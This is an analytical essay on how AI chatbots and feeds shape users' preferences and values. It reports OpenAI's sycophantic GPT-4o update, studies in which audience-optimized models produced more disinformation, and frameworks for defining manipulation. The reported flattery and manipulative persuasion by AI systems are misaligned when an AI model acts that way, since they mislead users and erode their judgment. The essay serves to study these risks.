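A milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

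In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the flattery. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favor agreeable replies and that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

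In OpenAI's A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, judging it much as an editor would, said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would discourage replies that people enjoy at first and regret later. But long-term satisfaction also rises if users come to want what the assistant gives them, so rewarding it could add an incentive to change what people want, which ratings of single replies don't create.

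The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to flattery in a released product. OpenAI did not say how much of the shift came from the ratings, and it reported no measurements of how the flattery affected users' opinions or values.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In their more successful method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

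With that method, the trained models beat their original versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content:

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
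| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior (social media) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. Most of the other increases are small in absolute terms, but they occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

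El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's product descriptions from before and after it was trained to compete for buyers. People preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Only about three more pitches in a thousand contained misrepresentation after training, so most of this gain must have come from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing.

The models in this study wrote one message for a whole audience, much as an advertising agency does. Each simulated customer also made only one choice, so the models could not gain by changing anyone's tastes over time.

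### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with human participants. The researchers first compared advice from 11 language models with advice from humans, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models were available by August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

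The researchers then tested the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. Those with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with a critical one, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. In another experiment, advice had the same influence whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

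The critical chatbot makes these numbers hard to interpret. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the differences may therefore come from the criticism, which could have made people more willing to apologize and less willing to return.

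These results suggest that training would favor flattery if return visits counted towards the reward, but they do not establish that it would favor changing people's judgment. Users might come back only because approval is pleasant, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether users' new conviction that they were right also brought them back.

Evidence from more extreme cases has a similar gap. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on delusions among chatbot users, cites Moore and colleagues' finding that conversations tend to continue longer when the chatbot endorses a user's delusions. But people with stronger delusions may both write more and draw more endorsement from the chatbot, so the endorsement may not be what keeps them talking.

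### How ChatGPT makes money

Whether a company wants people to return more often depends partly on how it earns money. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying for it in early 2025, according to estimates in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI began testing advertisements in 2026. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says the ads help fund the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan, and that people on the Free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

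ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By October 2026, its ads had reached 89 countries, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that over 100,000 advertisers had used the service and that it was earning income at a rate of $1 billion a year in September. ChatGPT's more expensive plans have no ads.

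The system that picks ChatGPT's ads works much like a recommender. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can pay for views or clicks. As of August 2026, it used the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and her type of device (Help Net Security, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026). If she opts in to personalized ads, it can also use her past activity, including the ads she has interacted with.

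OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. In its advertising principles of January 2026, OpenAI also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." If this is true, ChatGPT's objective differs from that of most feeds. But the statement covers only time spent, not other measures of engagement such as return visits or ratings, and outsiders cannot check which signals the company uses.

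OpenAI still has a reason to want more conversations, because they give it more places to show ads. The assistant acquires that objective only if someone builds it into the training or uses it to choose between versions. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. None of OpenAI's published descriptions of its training mentions a signal that rewards this.

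The line between answers and ads is less clear when ads can hold a conversation. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* describes "Business Agents", chatbots that advertisers can include in a campaign to answer customers' questions about their products inside ChatGPT. If a developer trained these agents on completed sales, the agents would have roughly the objective that El and Zou studied, but with real buyers and a separate conversation for each one.

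### Objectives other than approval

Developers can train models on feedback without rewarding approval. The same process can penalize flattery, as OpenAI's main reward signal apparently did before the April 2025 update. After withdrawing the update, the company promised to test new models for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioral problems, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would change its training and standing instructions to steer ChatGPT away from flattery.

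Users' own wishes also limit the benefit of flattery. Anderson and colleagues note that people complained when ChatGPT became too flattering and complained again when it became cold. For many tasks, such as fixing a program, a user can tell at once whether the answer worked, so her approval is a good guide to its quality. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much she uses the model, so a company that relies on subscriptions needs her to renew but gains nothing directly from longer conversations.

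The strongest evidence of learned manipulation also comes from simulated users. A language model that plays a user may be easier to fool than a person, and unlike a person it can't slowly learn that its adviser praises everything. But real people liked the flattering GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests.

Anderson and colleagues propose that every developer offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. This mode would take into account delayed results, such as whether people regretted a decision or made progress towards a goal. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that works through problems with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

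A model trained to reduce users' reported regret would have a reason to disappoint them now for the sake of later results. But it would also be optimizing over a long period, and it could reduce a man's regret either by helping him choose a better job or by persuading him to be content with a bad one. The developer couldn't tell these apart from his reported regret alone, so they would also need evidence about the job.

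### Measuring change over months

No experiment described so far followed the values of chatbot users for more than a few days. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that researchers should treat a chatbot as an intervention and track its effects on people with psychological questionnaires, some of which measure basic values such as openness to change. The randomized trials they review lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence on the chatbot.

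A trial of values would have to be longer and much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group at the end (15.7/0.05²). If a third dropped out, each group would have to start with about 9,400. Dropouts could also bias the result. If people who dislike flattery left the flattering chatbot early, the trial would overstate its effect on the average user.

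To test how the training objective affects users' values, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in their training signals. One assistant might be trained on ratings of single replies, and another on both those ratings and return visits. A third group would use no assistant, as a baseline, because people's goals also change as they age, move or change jobs. Repeating the questionnaire about people's goals some months after the trial would help distinguish a lasting commitment from a habit of agreeing with the chatbot.

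Records of ordinary conversations can cover far more people and longer periods, and can preserve timing that a single test misses. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks may be a warning sign. However, such records can't establish what caused a change, and software that infers a person's traits from her messages only weakly approximates them. Simulated users avoid exposing anyone to harm, but they drift into unrealistic behavior over long periods and can't reveal risks that are absent from the data behind them.

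Most of the long-term records belong to the companies that run the chatbots, so some researchers ask users to donate their conversations. The researchers then don't need a company's permission, but they get a sample of people who are unusually willing to share their chats.

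## Whether goal-directed influence is worse, and whose values should judge it

Having an aim and adapting to the listener don't by themselves make influence wrong. A good violin teacher wants her pupil to care about things he doesn't care about yet, such as playing in tune, and she chooses each exercise based on how he reacted to the last. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, she pursues an objective at least as clearly as any feed does, and she adapts to one person for years. If these traits made influence wrong, her influence would be worse than television's.

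*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a software version of this objection. A reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of math exercises has a built-in incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on it. The example counts against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. A person can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender to get her to study more math.

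Any moral difference between the teacher and the feed must therefore come from something else. Applying each proposed explanation to a teacher, an advertiser and a novel is a useful test, since most people accept teachers and novels but distrust some advertising.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Such influence can cost her money, but they think the deeper harm is to her autonomy. Hiding the influence matters, according to Carroll and colleagues, because a person who doesn't know about it can't consent to it and may fail to resist it.

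*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. It cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations.

Much depends on whether the influence hides its aim or only its technique. A hidden technique seems harmless in cases where the aim is open. A violin teacher may follow a hard piece with an easy one to restore her pupil's confidence, without telling him why. He doesn't notice the technique, but he knows that she wants him to play well. A novelist hides the ending from readers who would be annoyed to learn it early. Everyone knows that a car advertisement exists to sell cars, but a paid endorsement that looks like a friend's advice hides that aim.

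Feeds are harder to judge by this standard. Most users probably know that social media companies want them to stay, but not what the software has inferred about them or which of their reactions it counts. Carroll and colleagues note that people can be unaware of how a system decides, how engineers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. If every post were labeled "We chose this to keep you here," little would be hidden, but the posts might hold users' attention just as well. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covertness will on average produce more manipulation, but warns that relying on covertness as a measure backfires in some cases.

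### Careless influence

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is sometimes open and that its defining feature is carelessness. The manipulator is indifferent to whether his influence gives the other person good reasons. For example, a father who sulks until his daughter agrees to visit is manipulating her, even if she can see what he is doing.

The teacher passes this test if she chooses an explanation because it helps her pupil understand. Many advertisers fail it, because they would use a catchy jingle as readily as an honest price comparison if both sold equally well. One novelist may want readers to understand why a decent man joined a lynch mob, while another only wants them to keep turning pages. Few people would object to the page-turner, so carelessness alone doesn't make influence seriously wrong. It also matters what the influence changes and by how much.

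The influence of an engagement-driven feed is better described as careless than as hidden. Training favors posts for the reactions they get, and whether a post gives anyone a good reason to believe or want something matters only if it affects those reactions. The same is true of a chatbot whose software sends whichever reply is predicted to change the user's opinion most. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested such a system, accuracy fell slightly in the open-source models. One can make this criticism without attributing an attitude to the software, by checking whether anything in its objective or rules depends on the quality of the reasons.

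Optimization also makes carelessness more dangerous. A careless pamphleteer often guesses wrong about what will move people, and his mistakes push readers in different directions, whereas a carelessly designed optimizing system keeps whatever worked, so its effects can build up in one direction. But this is a reason to change the objective, for example by penalizing false claims, rather than to prefer media that don't optimize.

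### Aims that the person would reject

People who sign up for Spanish lessons share their teacher's aim, but a feed's users seldom share the company's aim of increasing their viewing time. This difference may explain why people welcome a program that adapts its vocabulary drills to them but resent a slot machine that adapts its payouts.

However, influence can be acceptable without a shared aim. A shopkeeper wants to sell a coat at a high price, his customer wants to pay less, and neither wrongs the other by saying so. Readers seldom know what effect a novelist wanted to have on them. A reader might even be glad that a book shook her faith in her country, though she would have refused to read it had she known that it would.

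The test also gives an awkward result for the teacher, because a seven-year-old who hates scales rejects her aim. One could reply that he will endorse it once he can play, but by then she will have partly shaped his opinion of music. If later approval excuses the teacher, it might also excuse a feed whose users have come to love what it shows them.

### Public messages and accountable authors

A broadcast leaves a shared record, so other people can answer it. If a newspaper prints a false story about a local mosque, a rival paper can rebut it and reach many of the same readers. If software shows a different version of the story to each of a million people, the rival may never see most versions or learn who read them.

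The law has a similar problem with personalized advertising. Courts usually test an advertisement by asking how a reasonable person would take it. Carroll and colleagues report the legal scholar Willis's argument that courts can't apply this test to an advertisement that targets a specific person at a specific point in her day. Companies that personalize this way may also generate too many versions to monitor, or to recover when a court asks.

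But plenty of acceptable influence is private. Therapists, friends and violin teachers all adapt what they say in private conversations. Public influence can also do harm, as the printed stories that fed the European witch hunts did. Private teachers are at least accountable in person, since parents can ask a teacher why she assigned a certain piece and dismiss her if they don't like the answer. A novel has an author's name on the cover, and an advertisement usually names a company.

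There may be nobody who can explain why a feed showed a particular girl forty videos about dieting in one evening. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable the systems become. That establishes whom to blame, but the designers may still be unable to explain what the feed showed her, as an author could explain what they wrote. A company could partly fix this by recording what it showed each user and letting independent auditors search the records. Feeds are therefore closed to public scrutiny because of how companies run them today, not because they optimize.

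A single public message isn't neutral either. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences imposes the majority's norms on everyone else, and that adapting to individuals respects their right to define their own values. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization can lead to manipulation and lock in people's values, and proposes limiting it with safety rules that apply to all users.

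### The four parts of AI manipulation

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of AI manipulation. Instead, they describe four features that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** changing the person would raise the system's score in training.
- **Intent:** in changing her, the system appears to be reasoning or planning about how the change affects its objective.
- **Covertness:** she is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
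- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. An untrained system could manipulate someone by chance, and a language model can pick up manipulative behavior by imitating characters in the novels it was trained on.

Intent is the most disputed of the four. The argument for requiring it is that a definition without it covers accidents. For example, a system that is still trying out actions at random may once do something covert and harmful that its objective rewards. Calling this manipulation seems too harsh if the system doesn't do it consistently. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* likewise says that intent separates incidental effects from a systematic pattern.

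The argument against requiring intent is that nobody agrees on how to measure it. Ashton proposes that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An investigator would need to know how the system represents the world to establish foresight, and a language model's representation is implicit and hard to read. A law that required proof of intent might therefore be hardest to enforce against the most capable systems. Financial law already differs by country on this requirement, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

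One less demanding option is to use Kenton and colleagues' test for agents to check whether a system adapts to preserve its influence. Another, proposed in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, is to focus on influence that is not accidental. The philosopher Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of it, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This would apply to a company that sets a target for viewing time and never checks how its software reaches it, even if the software intends nothing.

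Carroll and colleagues mostly side with the hidden-influence view on covertness. They argue that influence is persuasion when the person knows about it and agrees to it, coercion when the person knows but doesn't agree, and manipulation when the person doesn't know. The case of the sulking father doesn't fit these categories. His daughter knows what he is doing and dislikes it, but she can still stay at home, so he has hardly coerced her.

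Harm is probably where the teacher and the feed differ most, but it is also the hardest feature to judge, because one has to say how the person would have turned out otherwise and whether that would have been better. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations because people rarely bother to change it back. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say it harms people by bypassing their judgment.

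### When a system can change the standard

A system that influences preferences can satisfy its users either by serving them better or by making them easier to please. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, conclude that once people have used an adaptive system for some time, it is impossible to know which has happened. That is too strong if there is a control group, since a randomized trial could detect a change in preferences. But the trial couldn't determine whether the new preferences were better than the old ones.

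Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes (or remains) a conspiracy theorist, and if it leaves him alone, he returns to normal. By his original preferences, each step with conspiracy theories is worth −100. By a conspiracy theorist's preferences, it is worth +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is always worth 0, that he starts out normal, and that the system runs for five steps:

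| Preferences used to judge | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 0 | −500 |
| The conspiracy theorist's preferences | 0 | +500 |
| Whichever he has at each step | 0 | −100 + 400 = +300 |

The two versions of Bob disagree completely about the change, though neither has miscalculated. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

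Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's case with other stories to show that the mathematical structure alone may not reveal which preferences should count. The same numbers could also describe a man whose coach gets him to take up running. He hates the first session, loves the later ones, and gives up if the coach stops calling. Most people would side with the runner, even though most readers will side with the original Bob.

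### Eight candidate objectives

To study the choice in general, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function is no longer fixed. It depends on the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. The designer then has to specify which cognitive state judges each step. They compare eight answers. The last column applies each one to Bob, using the numbers above:

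| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness | Shows Bob the theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His current ones | Rewards making him easier to please | Yes |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Ignores his objections before the change | Yes |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | Holds him to views he might outgrow | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on those preferences | No |
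| Constrained real-time reward | His current ones, but the system may not alter their course | Often permits only doing nothing | No |
| Myopic reward | His current ones, one step at a time | Can still favor harmful influence such as clickbait | No |
| Privileged reward | A set that someone declares correct | Someone has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing | No |

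Real-time reward and final reward both resemble how some existing systems are trained. Training a recommender by reinforcement learning resembles optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings resembles optimizing final reward, because a reply can earn a good rating by changing the rater's mind as well as by being right.

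Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about real-time reward. Suppose a system can permanently change a person, and the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy influences the person, however much reward the change loses at first. The celebrity feud in the earlier worked example had this structure. For Bob, showing the theories becomes worthwhile at the third step.

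The objectives that leave Bob alone fail in other cases. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, initial reward favors keeping him one, and even converting him again if he recovers by himself. It can also reward changing someone away from the preferences it uses as the standard. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life. He comes to hate it, but initial reward and natural shifts reward both still count every day of it as a success.

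ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious objective. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD") if it does at least as well as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among such policies, the system picks one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without doing worse by another. This allows influence that the person would welcome whichever of these preferences they came to have, such as Spanish lessons for someone who already wants to speak Spanish.

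But each of those selves has a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce. The rule would also stop the violin teacher from assigning scales to the seven-year-old. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may often be the only policy the rule allows, and suggest that in such cases people should ask whether to build the system at all.

They conclude that designers must either be so cautious that the system may do little or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

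### Earlier preferences and later approval

Judging a change by a person's earlier preferences protects her from a system that persuades her to want something she would have hated, but it also holds her to her earlier mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start and then trains to satisfy them. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would eventually have questioned them on his own. Asking him again every month might not help, because the chatbot may already have strengthened the view he reports.

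Later approval has the opposite problem. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging does, so it soothes them, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She sincerely approves of the result, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

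It can also be surprisingly easy to get people to endorse a preference as their own. Ashton and Franklin cite a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the preferences participants had just stated. Many participants changed their views to match the false record. So if a feed told a user that she loved true crime, her agreement would be weak evidence that she did.

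### Preferences about preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes judging changes to people's preferences by their meta-preferences, which are preferences about other preferences. Someone has a meta-preference if she enjoys trashy films but wishes she didn't, or is ashamed of disliking exercise. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. By this standard, a recommender would help him by giving him the taste and trap him by preventing him from acquiring it.

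On this view, penalizing departures from what a random feed would produce is the wrong remedy, because it ignores whether the user welcomes the change. Ashton and Franklin also point out that people care how their preferences change. A woman might be happy to become a vegetarian after reading about farming, but angry to learn that an app had made her one by showing her disgusting pictures of meat. They suggest that a system that could predict a recommendation's effect should ask the user's permission before making it, much as film ratings warn people about content before they watch.

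This proposal fits the case of the teacher better than the others do. An adult who pays for violin lessons wants to become someone who cares about intonation, so she has agreed to the change as well as to the lesson. The proposal also allows for the influence of novels, since many readers want books to change them. Under the same standard, a feed is objectionable if it gives a user a habit she wishes she didn't have, even if she clicks eagerly.

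Asking people is possible in practice. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. They also noted that a platform has a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time on it, and that some meta-preferences may be wrong to serve. For example, a man may wish he felt less sympathy for his neighbors.

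Ashton and Franklin admit a larger weakness, which is that a system could also try to change meta-preferences, even though they are more stable than ordinary preferences. It could then change the user's ordinary preferences with their apparent approval. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. Since meta-preferences are close to values, this standard works well for changes in taste but much less well for changes in values, where the system may be changing the standard itself.

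### Limits on the amount of influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will change what people want and propose limiting how much and how fast. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. If the distance between the two at time t is Δ(t), the system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

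B is a total budget for influence, and δ is the most influence permitted at any step. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described a similar idea, a region of "safe shifts" within which they would trust a recommender.

With a limit, nobody needs to decide whether each change is good. It would slow a harmful change and give the user, her family or a regulator time to notice. But the formula gives odd results in some cases. Suppose a system gives a listener a taste for jazz in the first week, which moves her preferences 0.1 away from the baseline, and she keeps the taste. That 0.1 counts again every week, so a budget of 2 is used up after 20 weeks even if the system never influences her again. The formula also compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push a person far to the left or far to the right, her expected position might not move, and the measured influence would then be zero.

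Choosing the baseline also involves a moral judgment. Kanwal and Tran say that minimal intervention may suit some settings, but that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. A program would then be allowed to change a pupil about as much as a tutor would. This seems sensible, but it works only because people have already decided that tutors' influence is good. If an advertising company chose the average advertisement as its baseline, its system could easily pass the same test.

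Besides this limit, Kanwal and Tran would require that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences or set her short-term wants against her long-term commitments, and that she endorse the outcome afterwards. The rule about factual errors addresses part of Klenk's worry about careless influence, and it doesn't depend on which version of the person is asked. The endorsement rule judges the outcome by her final preferences, so it has the same weakness as Alice's contentment, although the limit on influence would make that weakness harder to exploit.

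### Why leaving values alone is also a choice

Most of these standards treat a person's existing values, or those she would have had without the system, as the safe option. But those values also have causes, including parents, schools, advertisers and the feeds she used last year. Preserving them therefore favors earlier influences over new ones.

Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline fails when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They note that societies often shape preferences deliberately. Aristotle thought that moral education should train desire by habit, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They also cite feminist scholars who argue that people's preferences about work, care and obedience can't be taken at face value when unequal power has shaped them. An assistant that reinforced a wife's existing preferences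 in 1950 might have satisfied her while helping to keep her at home.

Carroll and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that most systems that deal with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so a designer who deliberately leaves these effects out of the model stops measuring them but does not prevent them.

This reply is a strong argument against the idea that a system could be neutral, but a much weaker defense of any particular influence. Doing nothing has consequences, but that doesn't make every alternative equally good or settle who may choose between them. When a government runs a campaign against smoking, it has to say what it wants to change and why, and voters can object. A company whose feed changes people's tastes while increasing viewing time has made no such case for the new tastes, and may not know what they are.
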